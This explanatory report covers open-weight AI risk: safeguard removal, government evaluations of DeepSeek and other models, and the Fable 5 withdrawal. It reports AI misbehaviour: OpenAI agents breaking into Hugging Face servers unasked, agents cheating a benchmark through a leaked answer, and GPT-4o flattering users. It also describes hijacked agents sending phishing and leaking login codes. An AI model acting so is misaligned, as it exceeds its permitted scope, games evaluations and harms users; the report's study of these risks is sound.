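# Dangerous capabilities found in AI models whose weights are already public

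## Why a released model cannot be patched or withdrawn

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone may download. Weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers, and they hold whatever the model has learned. A person who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model and change it. The weights of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stay on servers that the developer or a partner company controls, and customers only send requests and receive replies.

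Several of the strongest open-weight models of 2025 and 2026 came from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) have tested such models for dangerous abilities, including hacking into computer systems. Some of their results came out after the weights were already public. A developer who learns of a hazard before release can delay the release, add protections or withhold the weights. After release those options are gone, and how useful the finding is depends on who can still act on it.

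### What a developer hands over, and what stays behind

Most "open" releases are only open-weight. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes these from open-source models, whose developers also share the training data and the full code. Without those, outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch, but they can do nearly everything else, including running it offline, keeping sensitive data on their own premises, and adapting it to a language that the developer ignored.

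UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* says one benefit of open-weight models is that the provider cannot change or retire a model that a customer has built on. The same permanence makes a dangerous model hazardous to release, and the paper says that publishing one creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

Developers put some safeguards on their servers and others in the model's weights. Those on the server include filters that block harmful requests and replies, account monitoring, and bans for customers who break the rules. Those in the weights consist mainly of training that makes the model refuse certain requests. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the safeguards in them. A developer can publish its filters alongside the model, but anyone running the model can leave them off. The same model can therefore run with server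 safeguards on the developer's own service or with a host (a company that stores weights or runs models for paying customers), and without them on a private machine.

The refusals in the weights do not last either, because people who hold the weights can remove them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls safeguards "much easier to remove" from open-weight models than from closed ones, and AISI describes refusal training as often easy to reverse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) refers to thousands of text models that people have altered to disable the safeguards. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that hundreds of such versions appeared after OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation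 and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, listed more than 8,000 models under one common label for them. These counts show that removal takes no rare expertise, but they don't measure how many people use the altered versions or how many of the models are capable enough to matter.

Hardware is a bigger obstacle than the safeguards. The largest models need substantial computing power and skill to run and modify, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced groups, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a document by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai itself. But once a skilled team has removed a model's safeguards and shared the result, less skilled users can download it. Licence terms offer little help. Meta's licence forbade military use of its open-weight models, and Özcan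 and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users ignored it.

### How an embargo works in software

Software security has a routine for handling dangers that the public doesn't yet know about. Suppose a researcher discovers that a mail program lets strangers read other people's messages. She reports it privately to the company that makes the program, and the two agree to keep it secret for a fixed time, called an embargo, while the company writes and tests a fix. On the agreed date the company releases the fix, and either the company or the researcher publishes an account of the flaw, partly so that users understand why they should install the fix quickly. Users are usually at greatest risk between publication and installation, because attackers can read the account too.

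Keeping a software flaw secret until it is fixed leaves users running a faulty program without knowing it, but they benefit overall because a fix is on the way. This depends on three features of ordinary software. The flaw is a mistake, and the program still does its job once the mistake is removed. The company can write one fix that works for every copy. And the people running the faulty copies are the ones in danger, so they have good reason to install the fix.

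If a tester discovers that a published model can carry out attacks on computer networks, they can report it privately, but the developer may not reply. Mindgard, a company that tests the defences of AI systems, told Moonshot that it had got past the safeguards of the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, and had heard nothing back when CBS News reported the matter. A developer that does want to help can train and publish a safer version, but this doesn't change the copies of the original that people already have. The developer also can't cleanly remove the ability, because the skill needed to find a way into a network is largely the skill a defender needs to close it.

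The patching routine fails completely at installation, because the copy that most needs fixing belongs to the would-be attacker, who does not want the fix. The people in danger may never have heard of the model and have nothing to install. Nobody keeps a list of private copies, and there is no way to reach them.

An embargo on such a finding therefore has no natural end, because there is no repair to the model to wait for. Keeping the finding private might still allow time for repairs elsewhere, for instance to software that the model could be used to attack. The private report would then go to the people who can make those repairs.

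Parts of the old routine still work. Hosts can take a model down or replace it, which Casper and colleagues accept can make it much less accessible, though they see no reliable way to stop people using and sharing existing copies. A corrected version also helps when a flaw endangers the model's own user, because the person running the copy wants it fixed, as with the mail program. In agent hijacking, for example, an outsider plants instructions in a web page or document, and an AI assistant working for somebody else obeys them. But Tse and colleagues point out that a corrected version helps only where downstream developers choose to adopt it, whereas the host of a proprietary model can give the fix to everyone.

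In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model then behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. If testers had found something similar in gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's open-weight models, the company could not have replaced the copies people had already downloaded. Casper and colleagues report that the model is downloaded from Hugging Face over three million times a month.

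### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 a government forced the withdrawal of a leading closed model, and the episode shows what withdrawal takes. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had heavy safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it for defensive security work.

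Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company received an export control directive on 12 June. According to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, it came as a private letter from the Commerce Department. It required Anthropic to get permission before any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

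According to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*, the government's reason for the controls was that a trusted partner had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that gave users the abilities of Mythos. The partner was Amazon. Anthropic disputed that the technique gave users those abilities. During the dispute, it trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, by its own figures in *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), but raises more false alarms during routine programming. On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

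The withdrawal worked because Anthropic could cut off every user. The weights were on its own systems and those of a few cloud companies, and every request had to pass through one of them. Anthropic was also within reach of the American government, and it obeyed the order despite thinking it wrong. Ghaffary and Eastland note that the order raised legal questions about using export rules this way. The repair ran on the servers, in front of the model, so it reached every user at once and none could decline it. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the same order three days later would have shut down Anthropic's own service and left the downloaded copies running.

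Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The word "recall" fits loosely, since customers never possessed the model. A true recall would mean retrieving a product from everyone who has it, which nobody can do with published weights.

The order concerned foreign nationals, but the withdrawal also cut off Americans' access to the models for nearly three weeks. It may not have removed much capability from the world, either. Anthropic reports that every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the directive gave no specifics to weigh against it, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government had not made the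 order public.

### Three things a finding may show

Much of the dispute over Fable 5 was about what Amazon's researchers had found. They had got the model to do something its safeguards were meant to block, but the two sides disagreed about whether the behavior itself was dangerous. Reports on AI models often conflate such claims, three of which are worth distinguishing.

A capability finding shows that a model can do something dangerous. To produce one, testers try to draw out the most the model can do, a process called elicitation, and refusals get in the way. When the non-profit SaferAI compared models on hacking and biology tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that the testers could not finish the hacking benchmark, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology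 tasks (dual-use means useful for both good and harm). A low score can mean either that a model lacks the skill or that it declined to show it. This difference matters much more for an open-weight model than for a closed model whose refusals hold, which is why Tse and colleagues want developers to assess the most that a well-resourced user could get out of the weights, rather than how the model behaves on the day of release.

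A safeguard finding shows that a model's protections fail to stop harmful use. Amazon's report on Fable 5 was one, and Anthropic could act on it within weeks. When a model's weights are public, such a finding is still useful to hosts and describes what casual users will meet, but it gives little information about determined attackers, who can remove even good safeguards. CAISI (2026) reported safeguards separately from capabilities in its assessment of GLM-5.2, and warned that people who run the model themselves can get around the safeguards, however well these resist hostile prompts.

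In the remaining kind of finding, the model does something dangerous that nobody asked it to do. OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) raised this kind of worry in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test of their hacking skill. Such behaviour mostly concerns well-meaning users, who would gladly install a corrected version, so publishing one helps more here than it does against misuse. Some evidence fits more than one category. Mindgard reported that once Kimi K2.6's safeguards had failed, the model kept producing hazardous material without further prompting. But the testers had set out to break those safeguards, so what the model did afterwards is poor evidence of how it behaves with ordinary users.

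### Marginal risk and uplift

Even solid evidence that a model has a dangerous capability does not establish how much worse off the world is. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. Uplift is the improvement in what a person can do with a model's help, which testers can measure by giving people the same task with and without the model.

Suppose that 20 of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with a search engine alone, 30 with the best model already available, and 35 with a new model. The new model's uplift is 15 percentage points over the search engine but only 5 over the best existing model. Marginal risk depends on the 5-point gain, along with how many people would misuse the model and how much harm each could do. A model's own exam score measures neither uplift nor marginal risk, because the exam doesn't test what people can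 do with the model's help.

How dangerous a release appears depends partly on which models it is compared with. OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding from its own tests that the model was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models, open or closed. Özcan and colleagues call this standard sensible on its face but object that it shifts over time and that no outsider checks it. Closed models are also an awkward baseline, because an attacker who uses one has to get past its filters and risks losing the account, and so may be unable to use everything the model can do. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 was stronger on this point than most, because the company claimed that other public models found the same software flaws without anyone having to bypass their safeguards.

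Tse and colleagues also warn that small increases add up. If ten models in a row each raised the imaginary novices' success rate by only 5 points over the previous model, the rate would climb from 30% to 80%. They recommend that developers periodically review the whole run of releases and consider whether to change the threshold for publishing weights.

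## The United States government's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

DeepSeek, which few people outside China had heard of, published the weights of a model called R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later its iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Whether the model was dangerous quickly became a political question in the United States. The government took more than eight months to publish an assessment, and meanwhile the most prominent claims came from companies that sell AI or AI security.

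### Early claims about R1

Anthropic runs national security tests on its own and other companies' models, including one that checks whether a model can supply information about biological weapons that people cannot find on Google or easily look up in a textbook. In an interview published in *ChinaTalk* on 5 February (Schneider, 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said DeepSeek's model had done worse than almost any other the company had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against giving out such information. He also said he did not think the models available then were dangerous in this way, though they might become so later that year or the next.

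The test Amodei described measures a model's capability to produce hard-to-find information, but the fault he named was a missing safeguard. A model that refuses nothing may still give answers that are wrong or available in any good library. In the interview he gave no figures and did not explain how Anthropic graded the answers, so listeners could not tell how much R1 knew. He also argued that a model's power matters more for security than whether its weights are open, and that a weak model is no great concern either way. By that reasoning, R1's release was not alarming in itself, and his remarks were mainly a warning about its successors.

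Seven months later, Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, gave some figures in written answers to a committee of the House of Representatives. He reported in *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025) that R1 rarely refused questions bearing on national security. Anthropic had tested R1-0528, a revised version that DeepSeek released in May, on 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, all of which specialists had rated as concerning. R1-0528 refused 4, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12.

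The gap looks smaller in these numbers than it did in the interview. Anthropic's own models answered about half of the questions, although the congresswoman who had asked about the tests believed that Claude consistently refused such requests. Clark also concluded that the R1 models had no capabilities that would create "materially new national security risks". In Anthropic's biodefence tests, R1-0528 did about as well as the original R1. Clark still worried that a model which rarely refuses could speed up the work of people who already mean harm. He prudently did not reproduce the questions, so outsiders have to take Anthropic's grading on trust.

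Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and both men used the occasion to argue for tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China. Chinese commentators inferred a self-interested motive. ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek* translated a WeChat post whose writer agreed that AI safety matters but warned against people who use it as a shield for "technological hegemony".

Cloud Security Alliance's *DeepSeek R1 AI Model 11x More Likely to Generate Harmful Content* summarises tests by the security firm Enkrypt AI, which reported that testers could manipulate R1 into helping with chemical, biological and cyber weapons. Most of its headline results were ratios against different models. R1 was three times more biased than Claude 3 Opus, four times more toxic than GPT-4o, and four times more likely than OpenAI's o1 to write insecure code. These ratios show that R1's refusals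 were weak, but not whether its help was accurate or went beyond what a search engine would have turned up.

Clark conceded that Anthropic knew less about national security than the government did. He asked Congress to make CAISI permanent and wanted the government to develop tests that people would broadly accept as legitimate.

### What CAISI tested

CAISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September. The main public account is *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, issued by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to research and publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. It also told CAISI to assess how widely people were adopting foreign AI, the state of international competition, and whether rival countries'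 systems carried security flaws or "malign foreign influence". According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), no government agency had previously issued a comprehensive comparison of DeepSeek with the leading American models.

CAISI tested R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, the newest and generally the strongest of the three. It compared them with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Gpt-oss is the only open-weight model of the four. CAISI used 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), 13 of which measured performance. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and other federal agencies.

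CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself instead of sending requests to DeepSeek's own service, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025). This was the right choice because the results describe what anyone who downloads the weights will get. CAISI could not do the same with the three closed models, so those models' results may partly reflect protections on the developers' servers. Members of the public would encounter those protections too, but the comparison would then be between a model on its own and a complete service.

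### Hacking and other skills

CAISI published the main scores side by side in December 2025 in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, which assessed a later Moonshot model. The scores agree with the figures Ticong reported from the September evaluation. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved on five of the benchmarks. CVE-Bench tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in real software, Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair real programs.

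| Benchmark | R1 | R1-0528 | V3.1 | gpt-oss | Opus 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 26.7 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 42.2 | 66.7 | 65.6 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 49.5 | 46.9 | 73.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 25.4 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 42.6 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 72.6 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 71.2 | 78.8 | 86.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 58.3 | 73.3 | 77.6 | 72.9 | 66.7 | 91.9 |

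NIST reported that the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks" than the best DeepSeek model in hacking and programming. The best American score was 22% higher than V3.1's on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, but more than 80% higher on each of the two hacking benchmarks. The most capable hacking models in late 2025 were therefore still closed ones.

DeepSeek was improving quickly, though. Between R1 and V3.1, both released in 2025, the share of Cybench tasks solved rose from 16.7% to 40%.

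The gpt-oss column matters most for judging marginal risk. OpenAI's open-weight model beat V3.1 on both hacking benchmarks, so V3.1 seems to have added little for a would-be hacker who could already download gpt-oss. However, V3.1 was better at programming than gpt-oss, and programming help is also useful for writing malicious software. The marginal risk of R1-0528 is harder to judge because it came out before gpt-oss.

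The Cybench scores warrant some caution. NIST later disclosed, in a post on AI agents that cheat in tests, that agents had found a Cybench solution in a configuration file where CAISI's staff had accidentally left it. Such leaks raise scores, but nothing in the post suggests that they would favour one country's models. A larger limitation is that none of these benchmarks measures uplift.

### Hijacked agents and jailbreaks

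The widest gaps were in security. CAISI gave ordinary jobs to agents built on each model and tried to hijack them with planted instructions. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to abandon their jobs and follow the planted instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and passed on users' login details.

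The individual rates are more informative to a user than the ratio. Ticong reports that R1 tried to send out two-factor codes, the one-time numbers that protect an account when a password leaks, in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while the leading American model sent none.

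NIST described R1-0528 as DeepSeek's most secure model, although V3.1 was newer. Someone who switched from R1-0528 to V3.1 because it was better at programming also got an assistant that was easier to manipulate into acting against them. A user who knows this can choose another model, or not let the agent open email and handle passwords.

CAISI also tested how the models respond to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American reference models responded to 8%. Ticong gives slightly different figures, 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models, on requests that included phishing and malicious software.

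Skilled attackers can strip out an open-weight model's refusals anyway, so the 94% result was useful mainly to hosts and to companies that offered DeepSeek's models to the public, such as a shop with a customer service chatbot. It meant that they could not rely on the model to refuse bad requests and would need their own filters.

### Censorship and downloads

CAISI tested for political bias with 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, though the rates were fairly low. Ticong reports that V3.1 matched such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. Since CAISI ran the weights itself, the bias must come from training, and a business that runs DeepSeek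 on its own machines will get it too.

Other researchers had already noticed the pattern. In June 2025, China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* cited data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai showing that R1-0528 was the most strictly controlled model DeepSeek had released. The model gave stock answers to sensitive political questions, like those in state media. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reported that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official messaging. By contrast, people routinely remove refusals of dangerous requests from open-weight models.

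Finally, CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing sites had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, though from a small base, because R1 appeared that month. Use through hosts was also growing. V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. By Ticong's account, this was about 25% more than the American open-weight comparison model had received in its first month.

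In December, NIST reported that Kimi K2 Thinking had only 10% as many first-month downloads as R1, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss. These figures imply that gpt-oss had at least about twice as many first-month downloads as R1. Chinese models have since gained ground as a group, not only DeepSeek's. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that people have adapted Alibaba's Qwen models into more than 100,000 other models on Hugging Face, the largest such family on the site.

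### What the evaluation left out

CAISI's published findings do not address whether DeepSeek's models could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. According to Daily Security Review, the benchmarks covered software engineering, cybersecurity, question answering, mathematics and safety. GPQA includes difficult science questions, but a high score shows general scientific knowledge and is only weak evidence that a model could help with the practical steps that make a weapon hard to build. Even if the jailbreak tests included requests about weapons, the response rates would show only how often R1-0528 answered, not whether its answers were correct or hard to find elsewhere.

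The evaluation did not check the claim that had caused the most alarm in February. Clark's written answers, dated 10 September, were more informative on biology, even though they came from a competitor and were based on 24 questions. CAISI has since widened its testing, and its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 compared how many sensitive biological questions each model's safeguards blocked.

CAISI also compared DeepSeek's models with those of only two American companies. It left out Meta's open-weight models and Google's models, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* noted that it also omitted xAI's Grok, which had produced misinformation and hateful language. CAISI tested only original versions of the DeepSeek models, and a modified version may be easier or harder to hijack than the original. Daily Security Review reports that, by some measures, modified versions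 of Chinese models on public sites outnumbered those of the main American providers' models combined.

### How the findings reached the public

CAISI published its findings 253 days after R1 came out, 125 days after R1-0528, and at least four weeks after V3.1.

NIST's announcement does not mention telling DeepSeek beforehand. Publishing without notice probably did little harm, because CAISI had used a common jailbreaking technique and attackers learned nothing from the results that they could not have found themselves. Early notice might have done some good, since DeepSeek was still training new models and could have made the next one harder to hijack, but it is not clear that the company would have responded. Clark noted that DeepSeek, unlike the main American developers, had published no policy committing it to test its models for dangerous capabilities.

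Others could work on the model's safety without DeepSeek. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, worked with Zhejiang University on a version called DeepSeek-R1-Safe. According to Ticong, Huawei says this version blocks nearly all common threats and resists jailbreaks better.

In a statement released with the evaluation, Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NIST, said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". NIST warned that the security flaws and censorship might put application developers, consumers and national security at risk, but its announcement doesn't advise developers or consumers on what to do. According to Daily Security Review, the evaluation advises businesses to prefer models that resist hijacking, add their own checks while the model is running, and consider political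 bias and the full cost before adopting one. This advice is sensible and should have been in the announcement, where a small company deciding whether to use DeepSeek would probably have looked first.

The evaluation added to an existing debate in Washington over DeepSeek. NASA and the US Navy had already told staff not to use it, according to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*. Representative Darin LaHood told Axios he hoped the findings would increase bipartisan support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies compared the models to Huawei, whose telecoms equipment the United States had restricted on security grounds.

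### Security findings and trade rivalry

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford, a developer who publishes AI models without the usual refusals, calls the evaluation a protectionist political hit piece. He accuses NIST of failing to distinguish three situations. People who use DeepSeek's own app send their data to servers in China, people who run the weights on their own computers send no data to anyone, and people who use a third-party host depend on that host's privacy rules. He says NIST counted local downloads as part of a national security problem although it had no evidence of spyware or hidden backdoors in the weights.

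He also objects that CAISI left out Meta's Llama and the French company Mistral's models, and did not test older American models, which he suspects were just as easy to jailbreak. He adds that CAISI measured Chinese political bias but not American bias, and that outsiders cannot rerun its private benchmarks. He attributes the jailbreak results to DeepSeek having spent less on safety training.

Good evidence supports the charge of mixed motives. The Action Plan put security testing and the state of international competition in the same assignment. Several findings have nothing to do with danger, such as the claim that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. NIST's current description of the centre's mission includes ensuring American dominance of international standards. CAISI's text was far more modest than Lutnick's statement. MeriTalk quotes its disclaimer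 that including models in the report does not "assert their superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general". CAISI also called its measurements imperfect and its results preliminary.

Whatever CAISI's motives, several things suggest that its numbers are mostly right. It published some results that favor DeepSeek, with V3.1 scoring higher than Opus 4 on the GPQA science questions and OTIS-AIME mathematics, and higher than gpt-oss at programming. Its finding of political bias fits what SpeechMap.ai and the Swedish agency found separately. CAISI has since reported favorable findings about other Chinese models too. It found Kimi K2 Thinking relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, and in 2026 it judged GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested.

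Hartford's argument about where the data goes also does not apply to CAISI's measurements. The testers ran the weights themselves, so the hijacking rates apply to the private, local use that he recommends. An agent on a disconnected machine cannot email passwords to an attacker, but people mostly want agents that can read their email and browse the web. Hartford accepts that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak. He tells developers to test any model they build on and to run a separate filter over its prompts and replies. Daily Security Review gives much the same advice.

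Hartford's criticism of the comparisons is stronger, though CAISI did include one other open-weight model, gpt-oss. He says its larger version is very easy to jailbreak, but readers can't check this from NIST's announcement, which gives one combined figure of 8% for the American reference models. A separate figure for gpt-oss would have shown how much of DeepSeek's weakness came from DeepSeek's own choices and how much is common to open-weight models.

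The national framing probably did the most damage outside the United States. A software company in Brazil or Indonesia considering V3.1 for an email assistant had good reason to care that the model sent phishing messages in 48% of hijacking attempts. But the US government presented that result as proof of American dominance, which made it easier for the company to dismiss it as salesmanship.

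## How government testers measured DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

CAISI took 253 days to report on R1. It reported on the next Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, 36 days after its release in November 2025, and kept up roughly that pace in 2026 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The 2025 reports gave percentages on separate benchmarks and left readers to compare them, but the 2026 reports estimate how many months a model trails the best American ones. This capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. The UK's AISI published its own estimate in July 2026, for hacking skills alone. The two agencies' estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 range from four to eight months.

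NIST judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable model from any Chinese developer at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. On the two hacking benchmarks from the September evaluation, it beat V3.1 on CVE-Bench, solving 50.5% of the tasks, but only equalled it on Cybench, with 40%. It beat gpt-oss on CVE-Bench but lost to it on Cybench, so the percentages could not show which of those two models was the better hacker.

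### Putting every test on one scale

CAISI solved this with Item Response Theory, a statistical method used in exam design. Suppose one class scores 80% on an easy paper and another scores 50% on a hard one. The marks alone don't show which class is better, but if a few pupils sat both papers, their results show how much harder the second was, and every pupil can be placed on one scale. Item Response Theory estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the record of who answered what. CAISI treats models as the pupils and benchmark tasks as the questions. Its calculation for V4 Pro covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

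In the simple version that CAISI chose, each model has a single ability, θ, and each task a single difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and the chance rises towards 100% as its ability exceeds the difficulty by more. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the observed successes and failures.

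The published scores are easier to read as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Under the formula, a given gap in ability between two models multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task, easy or hard. CAISI scales its scores so that a 400-point gap means ten times the odds. A 200-point gap then means about 3.2 times the odds (the square root of ten), which CAISI rounds to three.

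Take a task that one model solves half the time, so that its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 1. It succeeds 10 times in 11, or about 91% of the time. A model 200 points stronger has odds of about 3.2 to 1 and succeeds about 76% of the time. How much the gap matters depends on where the weaker model starts:

| Weaker model solves the task | 200 points stronger | 400 points stronger |
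|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 3% | 9% |
| 10% | 26% | 53% |
| 50% | 76% | 91% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* described 400 points as a tenfold jump in the probability of solving a task, rather than in the odds. A tenfold jump in probability is impossible for any task the weaker model already solves more than a tenth of the time.

The method also lets CAISI estimate missing results. CAISI used only some of V4 Pro's results on CTF-Archive, a collection of 285 difficult hacking puzzles, to estimate a full score of 32%. This is reasonable as long as the puzzles that are hard for other models are also hard for V4 Pro.

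The method's weak point is its single ability number, which would be strictly accurate only if a stronger model were more likely to succeed at every task. V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests but clearly lost to it at hacking and programming. An overall score hides such differences, so anyone worried about hacking needs a separate hacking score, which CAISI provided when it assessed GLM-5.2.

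### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month gap

CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. It gave equal weight to hacking, programming, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The overall scores were 1260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 999 for Opus 4.6, 800 for V4 Pro and 749 for GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. Opus 4.6's 199-point lead over V4 Pro means that its odds of solving a task are about three times as high. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead means that its odds are about fourteen times as high, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks on which V4 Pro has an even chance.

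To express a gap in scores as months, CAISI plots the scores of each country's best models against their release dates and finds when American models reached the same score as the Chinese model. V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

DeepSeek's own technical report rated V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. The table gives percentages from CAISI's reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, rounded to whole numbers. A dash marks a result CAISI did not publish.

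| Benchmark | V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive (hacking) | 32 | 39 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench (programming) | 44 | 42 | 60 | 78 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 74 | 75 | 79 | 81 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 46 | – | 63 | 79 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 90 | 91 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97 | 99 | 92 | 100 |

V4 Pro was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, whose problems are public. It was 16 points behind on PortBench, a private CAISI benchmark in which models rewrite working programs in another programming language. Public problems can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune models towards them, so V4 Pro's public scores probably overstate its ability. That doesn't fully explain the difference, because V4 Pro was also 14 points behind on CTF-Archive, which CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's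 GLM-5.2* (2026) lists as a public benchmark. The science and mathematics tests hardly separate the models, because every model in the table scores 90% or more. Most of the eight-month gap must therefore come from hacking, programming and abstract reasoning.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It also objected that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap between American and Chinese models, while Artificial Analysis's index shows a roughly constant one. The warning about an agenda is fair, given how the Commerce Department had used the 2025 evaluation. But CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not have picked them to make V4 Pro look bad. It was more selective in the chart comparing its results with DeepSeek's, where one half showed benchmarks that DeepSeek had reported and the other showed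 only the CAISI benchmarks on which V4 Pro fell behind.

CAISI's chart shows the American lead widening, but in its written findings CAISI claims only that the lead tends to be about eight months. Judging whether it is growing requires fitting trend lines to a small number of models, and two indices built from different tests can easily give different answers.

### GLM-5.2's abilities and its safeguards

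Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI published its assessment on 17 July. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Overall, it performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and in hacking about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months old. Z.ai had claimed that the model's programming ability was between that of the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on PortBench it scored well below even Opus 4.6. The company had published no results for hacking, resistance to hijacking, or safeguards, so the public depended on outside testers for all three.

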